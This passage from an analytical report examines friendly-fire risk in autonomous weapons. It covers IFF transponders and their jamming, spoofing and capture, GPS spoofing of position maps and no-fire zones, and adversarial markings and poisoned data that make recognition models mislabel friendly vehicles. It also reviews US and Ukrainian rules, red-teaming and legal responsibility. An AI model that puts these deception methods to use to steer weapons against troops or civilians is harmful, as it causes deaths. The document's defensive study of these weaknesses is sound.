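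The 1993 chapter lists three ways to defeat such a system. An enemy can exploit it to find friendly aircraft, spoof it to look friendly, or deny its use, for instance by jamming. Encryption is meant to prevent the first two. Without the secret key, an enemy cannot compose a query that makes the transponder reply, or a reply that the interrogator accepts. However, an enemy can record a genuine signal, which carries the right code, and transmit it again. Designers therefore make the code depend on the time as well as the key, so a recording soon becomes useless.

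NATO's current standard, Mode 5, works this way. NATO members ratified it in 2002 and set a deadline of mid-2020 for replacing the older Mode 4. According to Armada International's *À La Mode*, Mode 5 changes its code every few seconds. It also adds a random delay to each reply, so that replies from aircraft in close formation don't interfere with one another. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a 2014 assessment by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, describes another feature called lethal interrogation. This last query, sent just before a weapon fires, can draw a reply from a friend whose transponder is on standby.

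A valid reply shows that a working set with the current key and the right time lies in the direction of the query, but not who has the set. If two vehicles are close together, the reply may not show which of them sent it.

A friend can also fail to reply without any enemy action. *Incorrect time or wrong key indicator* (2021), an American patent, covers a transponder that warns its user when its clock or key is wrong, because either fault stops it from decoding genuine queries. In 2013, the American services and their allies tested Mode 5 together off the US East Coast. Most of the equipment worked together, but the test office found that Patriot and Aegis, the air-defence system on American cruisers and destroyers, both needed to improve their use of lethal interrogation. Aegis could not take part at first because the published start-up instructions for its interrogator were wrong. Some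 command systems could not pass on their information over Link 16. The services planned software fixes for these faults.

### Reported positions and visible markings

A friendly unit can instead report its position, usually by radio from a satellite navigation receiver, and software can mark it on a shared map. A weapon with the map needs no reply from the vehicle. But such systems depend on periodic updates, as DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* notes, and vehicles move between updates. A carrier travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres a minute, so a ten-minute-old report can be off by 5 kilometres.

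The drone over the farmland strip has no radio link, so it can use only the positions its crew loaded before launch. Those would cover the three carriers only if someone had planned their return before launch and the carriers had kept to the plan. A fibre-optic cable would solve this, because an enemy can't jam it and the operator could keep checking the target against a current map. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses now trail such a cable, up from about a fifth.

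A position report's accuracy depends on the vehicle's navigation receiver. If false navigation signals shift a carrier's reported position by 3 kilometres, the map marks the wrong location as friendly. This leaves the carrier exposed and protects any enemy vehicle at the false position. Like silence, an empty place on the map doesn't prove that no friend is there, because friends who haven't reported don't appear on it.

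Markings can identify friendly forces without a radio. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking*, American forces in the 2003 invasion of Iraq used thermal panels on vehicles and reflective tape on helmets, alongside digital maps and radar beacons. A thermal panel appears in a heat camera as a cold patch on a warm vehicle, while an infrared beacon flashes in night-vision goggles. A recognition model could learn to detect either.

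A marking is the weakest evidence of the three, because anyone who has seen it can copy it. *Fratricide Prevention* (2005), a blog essay, notes that an enemy with similar cameras can also see the panels and beacons, and that smoke, bad weather or a covered panel can hide them from friendly forces. It adds that many weapons can hit a vehicle from further away than these cameras can make out its markings. This limit matters less for a drone that flies close to its target.

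### How often is a silent contact a friend?

Suppose an area contains 40 friends and 60 enemies, all of the friends carry transponders, and no enemy can forge a reply. If F is the number of friends, E the number of enemies and r the share of friends whose replies get through, then

chance that a silent contact is a friend = F(1 − r) / (F(1 − r) + E).

If 95 per cent of the 40 friends reply, 2 friends and 60 enemies are silent, so a silent contact is a friend about 3 per cent of the time. If jamming lowers the reply rate to 50 per cent, 20 friends are silent and the figure rises to 25 per cent. A weapon that attacks every silent contact would then attack 20 friends instead of 2, even though the enemy has only blocked replies and not forged any.

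The owner can require a second piece of evidence, such as a hostile label from the recognition model. The table uses invented error rates from earlier examples, in which the model mislabels as hostile 2 per cent of ordinary friendly vehicles and 60 per cent of those carrying an enemy's marking. These errors are assumed to be independent of whether a reply gets through.

| Average out of 40 friends | 95 per cent reply | 50 per cent reply |
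|---|---|---|
| Attacked if silence alone is enough | 2 | 20 |
| Attacked if the model must also label them hostile | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| The same, with a marking on every friend | 1.2 | 12 |

If the weapon attacks only vehicles that fail to reply and that its model also recognises as hostile, jamming alone is a poor way to cause friendly fire. To cause large losses again, the enemy has to jam the replies and also mark the friendly vehicles, which is much harder. On these figures, the rule lets few enemy vehicles escape, because a weapon whose model recognises 90 per cent of hostile vehicles would still attack 54 of the 60.

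The ratio of friends to enemies can matter more than the jamming. Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 faced about 4,000 friends for each enemy. If 95 per cent of those friends had replied, there would still have been 200 silent friends for every silent enemy, so more than 99 per cent of silent contacts would have been friends. The 1993 chapter had already concluded that in any war in which the United States controls the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, so failure to reply is probably no justification for firing.

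Repeating the query helps only against brief faults. If one reply in 20 fails at random, three queries in a row will all fail about once in 8,000 times. But a transponder that has lost power or is beside a jammer will be silent all three times.

Engineers can make jamming harder but not impossible. Military users considered the older Mark XII, which included Mode 4, easy to jam. Its planned successor, the Mark XV, would have used longer pulses spread over a wider band, so that a receiver programmed with the spreading pattern could pick them out of the noise. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1990 because of its complexity and cost. Mode 5 has since adopted modern signal processing. But an autonomous weapon is most useful where jamming has cut the operator's link, and a jammer there may also block identification signals.

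### What a reply costs

In the Second World War, German night fighters carried a transponder called Erstling so that their own side could recognise them. The British built a device called Perfectos that sent the query Erstling was designed to answer. When an Erstling replied, a British crew could work out the German aircraft's direction and distance without using radar. German losses rose quickly in late 1944, and commanders suspected the transponder. They told pilots to leave it off until they were close to home, where German anti-aircraft gunners needed the signal. Tired crews often forgot to switch it back on, and the gunners hit more of their own aircraft.

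The British wanted to find German aircraft, not to make German gunners shoot at them, so this falls short of induced friendly fire. It also involved guns fired by people rather than autonomous weapons. But it is a documented wartime case in which an enemy interfered with identification signals and this led to friendly fire. The British did not forge or jam replies. The Germans stopped using their transponders because replying had become dangerous.

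Encrypted queries were meant to end this problem, but pilots did not fully trust them. Several told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had turned off their Mark XII sets over Vietnam as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that a query, even a friendly one, would reveal them. The worry persists because any transmission can help an enemy find its source, even if the enemy can't read it. Army Recognition quotes a Raytheon employee and air force veteran who calls limiting transmissions a primary way to avoid being found first. Lethal interrogation is a compromise in which a transponder on standby transmits only when a friend is about to fire, though it must still receive the query to respond.

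The equipment is also expensive. Armada International puts a Mode 5 set for a combat aircraft at between $274,000 and $487,000, far more than a small attack drone is worth. The weapon needs the part that sends queries, which generally costs more than the part that replies, so an army would lose the more expensive part each time a munition destroyed itself. An infantry soldier has little room for a transponder and its batteries, and would have to keep it charged for days in a trench.

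The chapter on air and sea targets raises the question of what an identification system is worth if it is too expensive for every friend to carry. In the earlier example, leaving half of the 40 friends without transponders has the same effect as jamming. If 95 per cent of the equipped friends reply, 21 friends are silent, and a silent contact has a 26 per cent chance of being a friend.

Allies with different keys have the same problem, because the weapon receives no reply from them, just as it receives none from a friend with no transponder. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado lacked one set of codes. Sharing keys more widely would close such gaps, but it would also give the enemy more chances to steal one.

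A captured set is worse than a stolen recording because it can keep producing valid replies. If 38 friends reply and 2 of the 60 enemies have working captured sets, one valid reply in 20 comes from an enemy. Owners try to limit this by changing keys often, so that a captured set stops working at the next change, or by building sets that erase their keys when opened. But a friend cut off from headquarters may also miss the new key. If one friend in ten does, the share of friends who reply drops from 95 to 85.5 per cent, and the chance that a silent contact is a friend rises from 3 to 9 per cent. Putting interrogators on attack drones would make capture more likely, because armies expect to lose such drones over enemy territory.

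### Tower 22 and the opposite error

On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted two unnamed officials who said the base may have mistaken the drone for an American one that was returning at the same time. If so, the defenders treated an enemy as a friend, which is the opposite of the mistake that causes friendly fire.

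Later findings don't support this. Within about a week, the military had initially assessed that nobody detected the drone, perhaps because it flew so low (Horton, Nakashima and Oakford, *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*). The Army's full investigation gave a third account, which Stars and Stripes (2025) published from documents obtained by The Washington Post. At 5:30 a.m., the watch team was following the American drone as it came in to land. A minute later, an unknown object appeared on their screen from the south. Nobody assessed it, and the explosion came four minutes after it appeared.

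Soldiers on watch told investigators that they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. The radars could not classify what they detected. Watching the friendly drone may have distracted the team, and the militia may have timed its attack for the landing. So the American drone did contribute, but probably as a distraction rather than because the attacking drone was mistaken for it. This remains uncertain because the Army withheld more than half of the 4,500-page report. The base had no weapon that could shoot a drone down, only electronic equipment to disable or divert one, so a correct identification would mainly have given people time to take cover.

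A base that fired on every unidentified object would be better protected against such an attack, but it would put its own returning drones at risk whenever their signals failed. How much risk is worth taking depends on what each mistake costs. Attacking a silent contact makes sense when

chance of an enemy × cost of sparing it > chance of a friend × cost of hitting it.

With 60 silent enemies and 2 silent friends, attacking is the better choice if sparing an enemy is more than a thirtieth as bad as hitting a friend. With 20 silent friends, sparing an enemy has to be more than a third as bad. Jamming silences more friends, so it should make the owner more reluctant to fire. In practice it may have the opposite effect, because crews who lose their signals tend to expect an attack.

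Militaries have long set different rules for this reason. In the early 1990s, US Navy fighters defending an aircraft carrier in wartime treated any approaching aircraft as hostile unless it could show otherwise, because a single attacker could cripple the ship. Fighters defending a wide area assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly, since other defences behind them could deal with it later. Someone must make this choice for an autonomous weapon before launch. A drone searching farmland for vehicles is more like the second case, because if it spares an enemy vehicle, another weapon may get a chance at it.

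### What armies are fielding

Before Ukraine introduced an identification system called UA DroneID in 2023, its units often coordinated drone flights in chat groups, and up to half of the Ukrainian drones brought down fell to their own side's jammers, air defences and interceptors. *‘Aerorozvidka’ and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe*, in Odessa Journal, reports this figure and a claim by Aerorozvidka, one of the system's two developers, that such losses then fell by about 90 per cent. If friendly fire had caused 50 of every 100 losses and other losses stayed the same, that would leave 5 out of 55, or 9 per cent. Aerorozvidka has an interest in the system, however, and "up to half" may describe the worst places rather than the whole front.

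UA DroneID sends a drone's encrypted flight data to Delta, where commanders and air-defence crews can see which drones are theirs. By 2025, more than 15 manufacturers had built it into their machines, including interceptors and ground robots, but the developers still planned to add physical protection for modules that the enemy captures. Cossack Labs' *What is UA DroneID?* gives its main purpose as reducing drone losses to friendly jamming and air defence, so it protects drones more than the people they might hit.

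Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, ordered the use of the shared picture at every level of the armed forces, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*. Units also use it to plan and report ground robot missions. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) reports 4,300 verified supply runs by robots from 82 units in two weeks of December. A planned route shows other units where a robot should be, but it isn't an identification signal and won't help if the robot gets lost.

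Interceptor crews already make a large number of friend-or-foe decisions. Ukrainian interceptors destroyed more than 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026, over a thousand a day, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine introduces remote control of interceptor drones from thousands of kilometres away* (2026). If crews had hit one friendly drone for every hundred hostile ones, they would have lost about 330 that month. A newer interceptor automates 95 per cent of the process, but Hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds* reports that an operator still selects the target, so the friend-or-foe decision stays with someone who can consult Delta.

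Khomenko reports in *Russia Integrates Identification Friend-or-Foe Technology Into Battlefield Drones* that Russia is testing a drone transponder that weighs less than 90 grams and uses the same national identification system as its crewed aircraft. Weight is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, at least for larger drones, but the risk of being detected remains. Yaroslav Honchar, the head of Aerorozvidka, told Militarnyi in *Russia begins testing IFF system for drones* that such a system can affect a drone's visibility, though he thought coordination with other aircraft mattered more.

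NATO's identification equipment is mostly for air defence. The American manufacturer RTX lists Mode 5 interrogators for Patriot and for smaller systems, including a compact one for shoulder-fired missiles. Viasat's *KIV-79 Mode 5 Micro-IFF Crypto Appliqué* describes an encryption unit small enough for some drones. In 2026, NATO's communications agency, NCIA, scored identification, among other things, at an exercise where members and companies tried out counter-drone equipment together. Troops then used such equipment under more realistic conditions at a field exercise in Latvia in August, according to NCIA (2026).

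Identification has worked less well for ground vehicles. The US Marine Corps once planned a device that would query a vehicle by radio and receive an encrypted answer. AFCEA's *Marine Corps Targets Identification* gives its accuracy as 99 per cent among up to eight vehicles. A European company later showed in tests that aircraft could query ground vehicles using Mode 5. But StrategyPage (2013) found that after more than a decade of serious attempts, no army had adopted an electronic device of this kind to protect ground troops. Ukraine's ground robots can now appear on Delta's map, but an attack drone that flies without a link can't receive the map in flight. It would have to query each vehicle itself, over a radio channel the enemy may be jamming, and then decide whether to attack those that don't reply.

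## What limits and procedures are proposed for commanders?

An attack drone that receives no map updates or replies from friendly forces in flight depends on what people decided before they launched it. A commander can restrict where, when and what it attacks, have a person approve each strike, and prepare to stop the whole fleet if one drone attacks friendly forces. The U.S. Department of Defense sets the basic rules for these decisions in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

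### The American directive

The current text took effect on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

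The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Tan recounts that in 2016 American diplomats at the United Nations described this vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. The directive also does not require a person to approve each attack. An officer who carefully chose the farmland strip, the hours and the vehicle types might therefore have exercised enough judgment, even though nobody looked at the carriers before the drone hit one.

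The directive's definition of a "failure" covers deception, because its list of possible causes includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. The farmland drone would count as having failed, even though it applied its targeting rule correctly. An attack on something that commanders and operators did not mean to target is an "unintended engagement". Developers must reduce the probability and consequences of such attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

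The directive requires tests to show that weapons work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a trial in which the drone flies only past unmarked friendly vehicles would not be enough. Developers must also make AI resilient to spoofing and adversarial attacks. Once a weapon is in service, the armed force that owns it must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require new tests. The directive sets no standard for how hard testers must try to deceive the weapon, so a team that tried only ten markings could report compliance.

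Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check that the weapon will keep to the intended area and time, that its targeting logic accounts for risks to non-targets, and that testing covers possible enemy actions. A modified weapon needs new approval if expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

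Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or drones against sudden attacks, as long as they engage objects and not people. The automatic gun on USS Jarrett caused the only documented friendly-fire incident that clearly involved an autonomous weapon. That type of gun would apparently be exempt from the review today, though not from the testing, because the crew used it to protect a ship from missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons in urgent cases.

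The directive does not cover unarmed machines or systems that are not weapons. A scout drone that reports a friendly convoy as hostile is probably exempt, even if an armed drone attacks the convoy because of that report.

It is hard to tell how closely the Pentagon follows its own rules. DefenseScoop notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included weapons for target recognition.

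Ukraine has a simpler rule, which requires a person to verify the target in the final stages. That person can catch a false label before an attack, but the rule doesn't help if the enemy has deceived the person too.

### Limits on area, time and target

The directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from an operator. A drone without a radio link can't receive instructions, so it must break off.

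Area and time limits have an advantage over safeguards that depend on the recognition model, because a marking on a vehicle can't change them. If the drone may attack only inside the strip and only between 2.00 and 2.15, a carrier that crosses at 2.30 is safe from it however the model labels the carrier.

Short missions help because friendly vehicles move around. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a friendly vehicle enters the strip once every ten hours on average, at random times. The chance that at least one enters during a search of t hours is

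1 − e^(−t/10).

The chance is 0.7 per cent for a search of four and a half minutes, which is about as long as the HARM missile flies, and 22 per cent for a search of two and a half hours, which is the Harpy's endurance.

A commander can also draw a no-fire zone around each friendly unit. The zone has to be large enough to cover everything that might have changed or been wrong since the unit last reported:

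radius = speed × age of the report + error in the unit's position + error in the weapon's position + danger distance of the warhead.

Suppose a carrier drives at 30 kilometres an hour and the last three terms add up to 100 metres. A two-minute-old report needs a zone with a radius of 1.1 kilometres, and a ten-minute-old report needs one of 5.1 kilometres. The larger zone covers about 82 square kilometres, more than twenty times the area of the smaller one. Any enemy vehicle inside the zone is also safe from the weapon.

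A drone without a link can't receive new reports, so its zones should keep growing during the flight and may soon cover the whole strip. Keeping friendly troops out of the strip until the drone's time runs out is then more practical. This works only if every crew knows about the order, and the three carriers in the farmland example may have been driving back because nobody told them.

These limits also depend on the accuracy of the weapon's navigation. If a false signal shifts the drone's calculated position by 3 kilometres, its permitted area and all its no-fire zones shift by the same distance on the ground. Troops in the middle of a no-fire zone with a radius of 1.1 kilometres then have no protection. The directive's order to break off doesn't solve this, because the drone can't detect that it has left the permitted area. A designer can reduce the risk by having the drone compare its satellite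 position with landmarks and its own measured movement, and hold fire when they disagree.

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target, but relied on a map that people had drawn. The people who draw such a map make part of the targeting decision, and they have more time and information than the drone. However, friendly troops may move after the map is drawn, which is a weakness of any boundary.

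Limits on target type are weaker against deception. A rule that allows attacks only on a type of tank that friendly forces don't use prevents many accidents, but it depends on the label that the recognition model assigns. If a marking causes the model to label a friendly carrier as that type of tank, the rule allows an attack on it.

The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a general class, such as all tanks of one model. Tan describes a case that falls between the two. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could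 by then be anywhere within 10 kilometres. That area of 314 square kilometres may also contain friendly tanks, which the operator's original choice of target does little to protect.

### What human approval adds

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader in the US Army, uses his own mistake to argue for keeping a person in the decision. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded.

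Ramos writes that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he objects to letting a machine make the decision. Software compares pixels with learned patterns, whereas a soldier also considers behaviour and context to work out what someone intends. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks more data and computing power won't close this gap, because close combat on the ground is chaotic and the enemy is trying to deceive.

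The argument has some merit for adversarial patterns in particular. A marking can make a weapon misclassify a troop carrier that is driving calmly towards friendly lines with its hatches open. A person who can see the carrier may notice how it is behaving.

His own case supports the argument less well, since a trained person with several sources of information still made the wrong decision. The sources may have been less independent than they seemed, because soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to interpret movement as the enemy.

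Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where he thinks sensors can easily distinguish objects. Past friendly fire gives reason to doubt this. The Patriot losses, the jet that USS Gettysburg shot down and the burst that hit USS Missouri all happened in the air or at sea. Forces have automated air and naval defence for longer, so such errors have had more opportunities to occur there. Even so, an empty sky made those jets easy to detect without making it easy to tell whose they were.

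The critics who warned in September 2026 that AI targeting may outpace human checks told Congress that human approval itself may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reports. An operator who approves everything can keep up with a fast machine but adds no protection.

Whether operators catch wrong labels depends on what else they can see and how much time they have to look at it. In an example with invented figures, an enemy has marked 100 friendly carriers and the recognition model labels 60 of them hostile. Operators who see only the label confirm nine in ten of the wrong labels, while those who consult a separate source, such as a current map of friendly positions, confirm one in ten. That check takes 30 seconds, but the system produces a new label every six seconds, so one operator can check only one label in five.

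| What the operator does | Share of wrong labels confirmed | Friendly carriers attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the label | 90 per cent | 54 |
| Checks every label against a separate source | 10 per cent | 6 |
| Has time to check one label in five | 74 per cent | 44 |

Human review loses most of its benefit when the system produces labels faster than the operator can examine them, even though a person still approves every attack. The army can add operators, slow the system down, or have it present only the labels that matter most. The last option gives the enemy another part of the system to deceive, because the software then selects which labels a person will examine closely.

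*Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, describes a fictional case in which a separate source catches a targeting error. Software that combines radar, heat and overhead images flags a convoy as hostile with 92 per cent confidence. Operators accept the recommendation, and the strike goes through the usual approvals. Moments before release, a separate intelligence cell, working from delayed voice messages, identifies the convoy as allies in borrowed, unmarked vehicles. The cell's information was slower than the software's, but it had not passed through the same model. An enemy who had planned the deception might also have jammed the voice channel.

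Ruzic wants operators' screens to display how uncertain the confidence score is, for instance "92 per cent, give or take 15". This should help with ordinary errors but would do little against an adversarial pattern, because engineers calculate the margin from ordinary pictures and the pattern makes the picture unlike them. He also suggests displaying where the information came from, how old it is and which parts nobody has verified. This is more useful against such a pattern, because an operator who knows that the hostile label is based on one camera has a reason to ask for a second source.

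He also recommends exercises in which the AI makes plausible but wrong recommendations, so that operators get used to rejecting them. The directive requires training and a screen that operators can readily understand, but it does not require a source of information separate from the weapon's own.

An army can also drop human approval without changing the weapon. Tan gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with one another. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. If that requirement depends on settings and procedures, a commander who is losing targets to jamming may be tempted to change them. The directive forbids American commanders to use a weapon more autonomously than it was approved for.

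### Ruzic's four proposals

Ruzic treats the risk of an AI misidentifying allies as a matter of protecting troops. His main concern is biased training data, which can make a model label an ally's Soviet-designed T-72 hostile with 89 per cent confidence. His proposals also cover deliberate deception. He argues that the Pentagon already has the principles it needs and should write them into contracts, so that a weapon that fails to meet them cannot go forward.

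Ruzic proposes that teams of data scientists, planners, electronic warfare specialists and liaison officers from allied forces attack each model before it enters service. They would try false sensor signals, poisoned training data and imitations of other vehicles. He writes that a programme manager can currently acknowledge such a team's findings and still field the system as an "acceptable risk". He wants the team to have the authority to block the system, which he says cybersecurity teams already have for networks.

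DARPA's SABER programme should produce better tools for these teams, but it can't settle what counts as a pass. Published defences usually weaken when the attacker knows about them, so a skilled team with full access to a model will nearly always find some pattern that deceives it. If one success were enough for a veto, the team would have to block almost every weapon that uses a camera. A more workable test would cover the whole system, including its area limits, other sensors and operator, and measure how often the system would attack a friendly vehicle.

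Simulations and trials would have to include vehicles from NATO members and other partners, as well as captured vehicles. They would also have to include false signals, damaged sensors and lost communications that leave the AI working from old data. Ruzic concedes that collecting data on so many vehicles is slow and expensive. The data would cover allied vehicles that a model had not encountered before, but testers would still have to add enemy markings to each type separately.

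Contractors would have to document where their training data came from and who handled it, measure how well the model resists attack, and keep a record of sensor and model inputs that nobody can alter. The record of the data's origin would make it easier to find the source of a backdoor afterward. The record of inputs would help investigators tell deception from malfunction, because they could examine the image that the model labeled. A single-use munition would have to transmit that image before it explodes, which a drone flying without a communications link can't do.

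Battalion and brigade commanders would know in advance when they may suspend an AI system in theatre, how their units return to manual methods, and how to preserve the data for investigators. Without such a plan, Ruzic expects commanders either to act too late or to give up a useful system too readily.

A US Senate committee has proposed making some similar requirements law. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would require means to intervene in or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. It would also set up a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An enemy may try a deception several times before it works, so comparing near misses from different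 units may reveal attempts that a single report would not.

The bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive enemies. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

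### Switching off and recovering

An army can lose many vehicles while it waits for a software update, even if RAND is right that the update may take only hours once the owner has discovered a deception. A commander who can switch the weapons off can avoid those losses.

Suppose an army launches 20 munitions an hour, and four of them attack friendly vehicles that the enemy has marked. If someone notices after 30 minutes, the army will have lost about two vehicles. If launches then continue until an update is ready six hours later, it will lose another 24.

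Stopping launches doesn't stop the munitions already in the air. If each one searches for 15 minutes and has no communications link, about five are still flying, and on average one will hit friendly forces. If each searches for two and a half hours, about 50 are still flying, and on average ten will hit friendly forces. A time limit on the search therefore also stops weapons that can no longer receive orders.

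The estimate of a few hours starts from discovery, and discovery may be the slowest part. The owner first has to learn that its own weapon destroyed the vehicle, then get a picture of the marking. Retraining the model may also introduce new errors. The Pentagon's directive requires testers to confirm that a weapon's software can be reprogrammed quickly. It also requires tests after each change to check that no critical safety feature has got worse, and it may require a new senior review if the enemy's countermeasures have changed substantially. An American unit might therefore wait much longer than a few hours for a repaired weapon.

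In the meantime, a commander could stop short of a complete shutdown by keeping the weapons flying but requiring approval for each attack, restricting them to areas with no friendly troops, or turning off only the version of the model that made the error. These options give an enemy less to gain from staging a single incident to get a sound weapon withdrawn. But they require crews who can still work manually, and crews who have relied on automatic targeting for months may be out of practice.

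### The cost in speed and targets

The obvious objection to these limits and procedures is that they take time, and an enemy that fields autonomous weapons sooner may kill more soldiers than friendly fire would. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, a memo that puts all the Pentagon's drone programmes under one manager, says the department "must move at the speed this moment demands". NSPM-11 likewise aims to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

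Ruzic replies that rushing loses time in the end, because one serious incident could halt a system for months, while testing takes weeks. Whether it does depends on how likely an incident is. Suppose testing takes six weeks and an incident would ground the weapon for 26. Testing then saves time on average only if it cuts the chance of an incident by more than 6/26, or about 23 percentage points, and few weapons are likely to be that dangerous. The stronger reasons for testing are to protect the troops' lives and keep the trust of allies, who in Ruzic's scenario would have demanded an immediate halt to joint operations if the strike had gone ahead.

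Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and former Marine, raised a related concern about the revision of the directive in a letter to the defense secretary dated 12 June 2026 (Gallego, 2026). He warned that a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights, which gives an enemy a reason to cause one. He asked how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". An enemy could value the political damage far more than the vehicle, so even a deception that rarely works might be worth attempting.

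Restrictions also let real targets escape. If jamming cuts the operator's link to the drone on 40 per cent of missions, and the rule requires the operator's approval just before impact, the army must abandon those missions. It can recover many of them by having the operator choose the target before the drone enters the jammed area, as Ukrainian crews do when they let software fly only the last stretch. But the operator then sees the target from further away, so it is harder to recognise.

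Some weapons, like guns that protect ships from missiles, have to fire within seconds and can't wait for approval, which is why the directive exempts them from senior review. Their commanders have to rely on other measures, such as switching the weapons to automatic mode only when an attack is likely and keeping friendly ships and aircraft out of the line of fire.

How much a restriction helps or hinders also depends on where the weapon flies. Deep in enemy territory, with no friendly troops for 50 kilometres, requiring human approval prevents little friendly fire and may let many targets escape, though it may still protect civilians. Over a contested strip that both armies cross, the same check could prevent most friendly-fire losses. A commander can set the rules by area and tighten them near friendly troops, provided the weapon's navigation can reliably establish which area it is in.

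## Who is responsible in law when the deception works?

The law of war does not forbid an enemy to cause friendly fire. The soldiers and equipment of the weapon's owner are lawful targets, so an enemy who may shell a troop carrier may generally also trick a drone into hitting it. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, expressly permits ruses, acts that mislead an opponent without breaking another rule of war. It lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples (Air University, *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol*). Kwik cites a manual on air and missile warfare that adds false electronic, optical or acoustic means, a description that fits adversarial patterns well.

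Legal difficulties arise mainly when a deception harms civilians or abuses a protected sign. Some members of the weapon owner's forces are also protected, including medics and soldiers too badly wounded to fight. An enemy may not trick a drone into hitting a field ambulance, just as it may not shell the ambulance itself.

### Whose attack is it?

The attacker has the strictest duties. Article 49 of the protocol defines an attack as any act of violence "against the adversary", whether in offence or defence. An attacker must check that the target is lawful, take feasible steps to spare civilians, and refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. A side that only deceives an attacker must take constant care to spare civilians, but it does not have to weigh their likely losses against the gain. If each side can claim that the other was the attacker,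 perhaps neither will take the precautions required of an attacker.

Responsibility is fairly simple to assign when an enemy breaks into a drone's command link and steers it. Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a person who seizes control of a weapon is responsible for its use "in accordance with the degree and the duration of the control exercised". A group of experts published the manual in 2020 as a statement of the law, but it does not bind states.

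Someone who deceives a weapon never holds its controls. The manual's commentary comes closest to this situation where it discusses hackers who only interfere with how a weapon works. It distinguishes three cases:

- The hacker knowingly or intentionally makes the weapon fire at a target, or a type of target, that he has chosen. He is responsible.
- The hacker intends the weapon to hit civilians or to strike indiscriminately, without separating military from civilian targets. He is again responsible.
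- The hacker can foresee that the weapon will become indiscriminate but does not intend it. He may have broken his duty of care, but Kwik infers that the attacker's duties stay with the owner.

These cases concern hacking, so they apply to a marking painted on a vehicle only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable, since a marking also changes what the weapon does without taking control of it.

William Boothby, a legal scholar who helped write the Tallinn Manual on cyber warfare, similarly distinguishes between diverting a munition and using it as one's own weapon. Kwik quotes his term "parry" for a deception that redirects violence away from its intended object. For example, a soldier parries a drone by using a decoy to draw it away from a tank and onto an empty barn. In Boothby's view, this soldier does not take on an attacker's duties, because he has not taken over the munition "with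 a view to using it as his weapon". Someone who makes the drone hit its owner's carrier is using it as his weapon.

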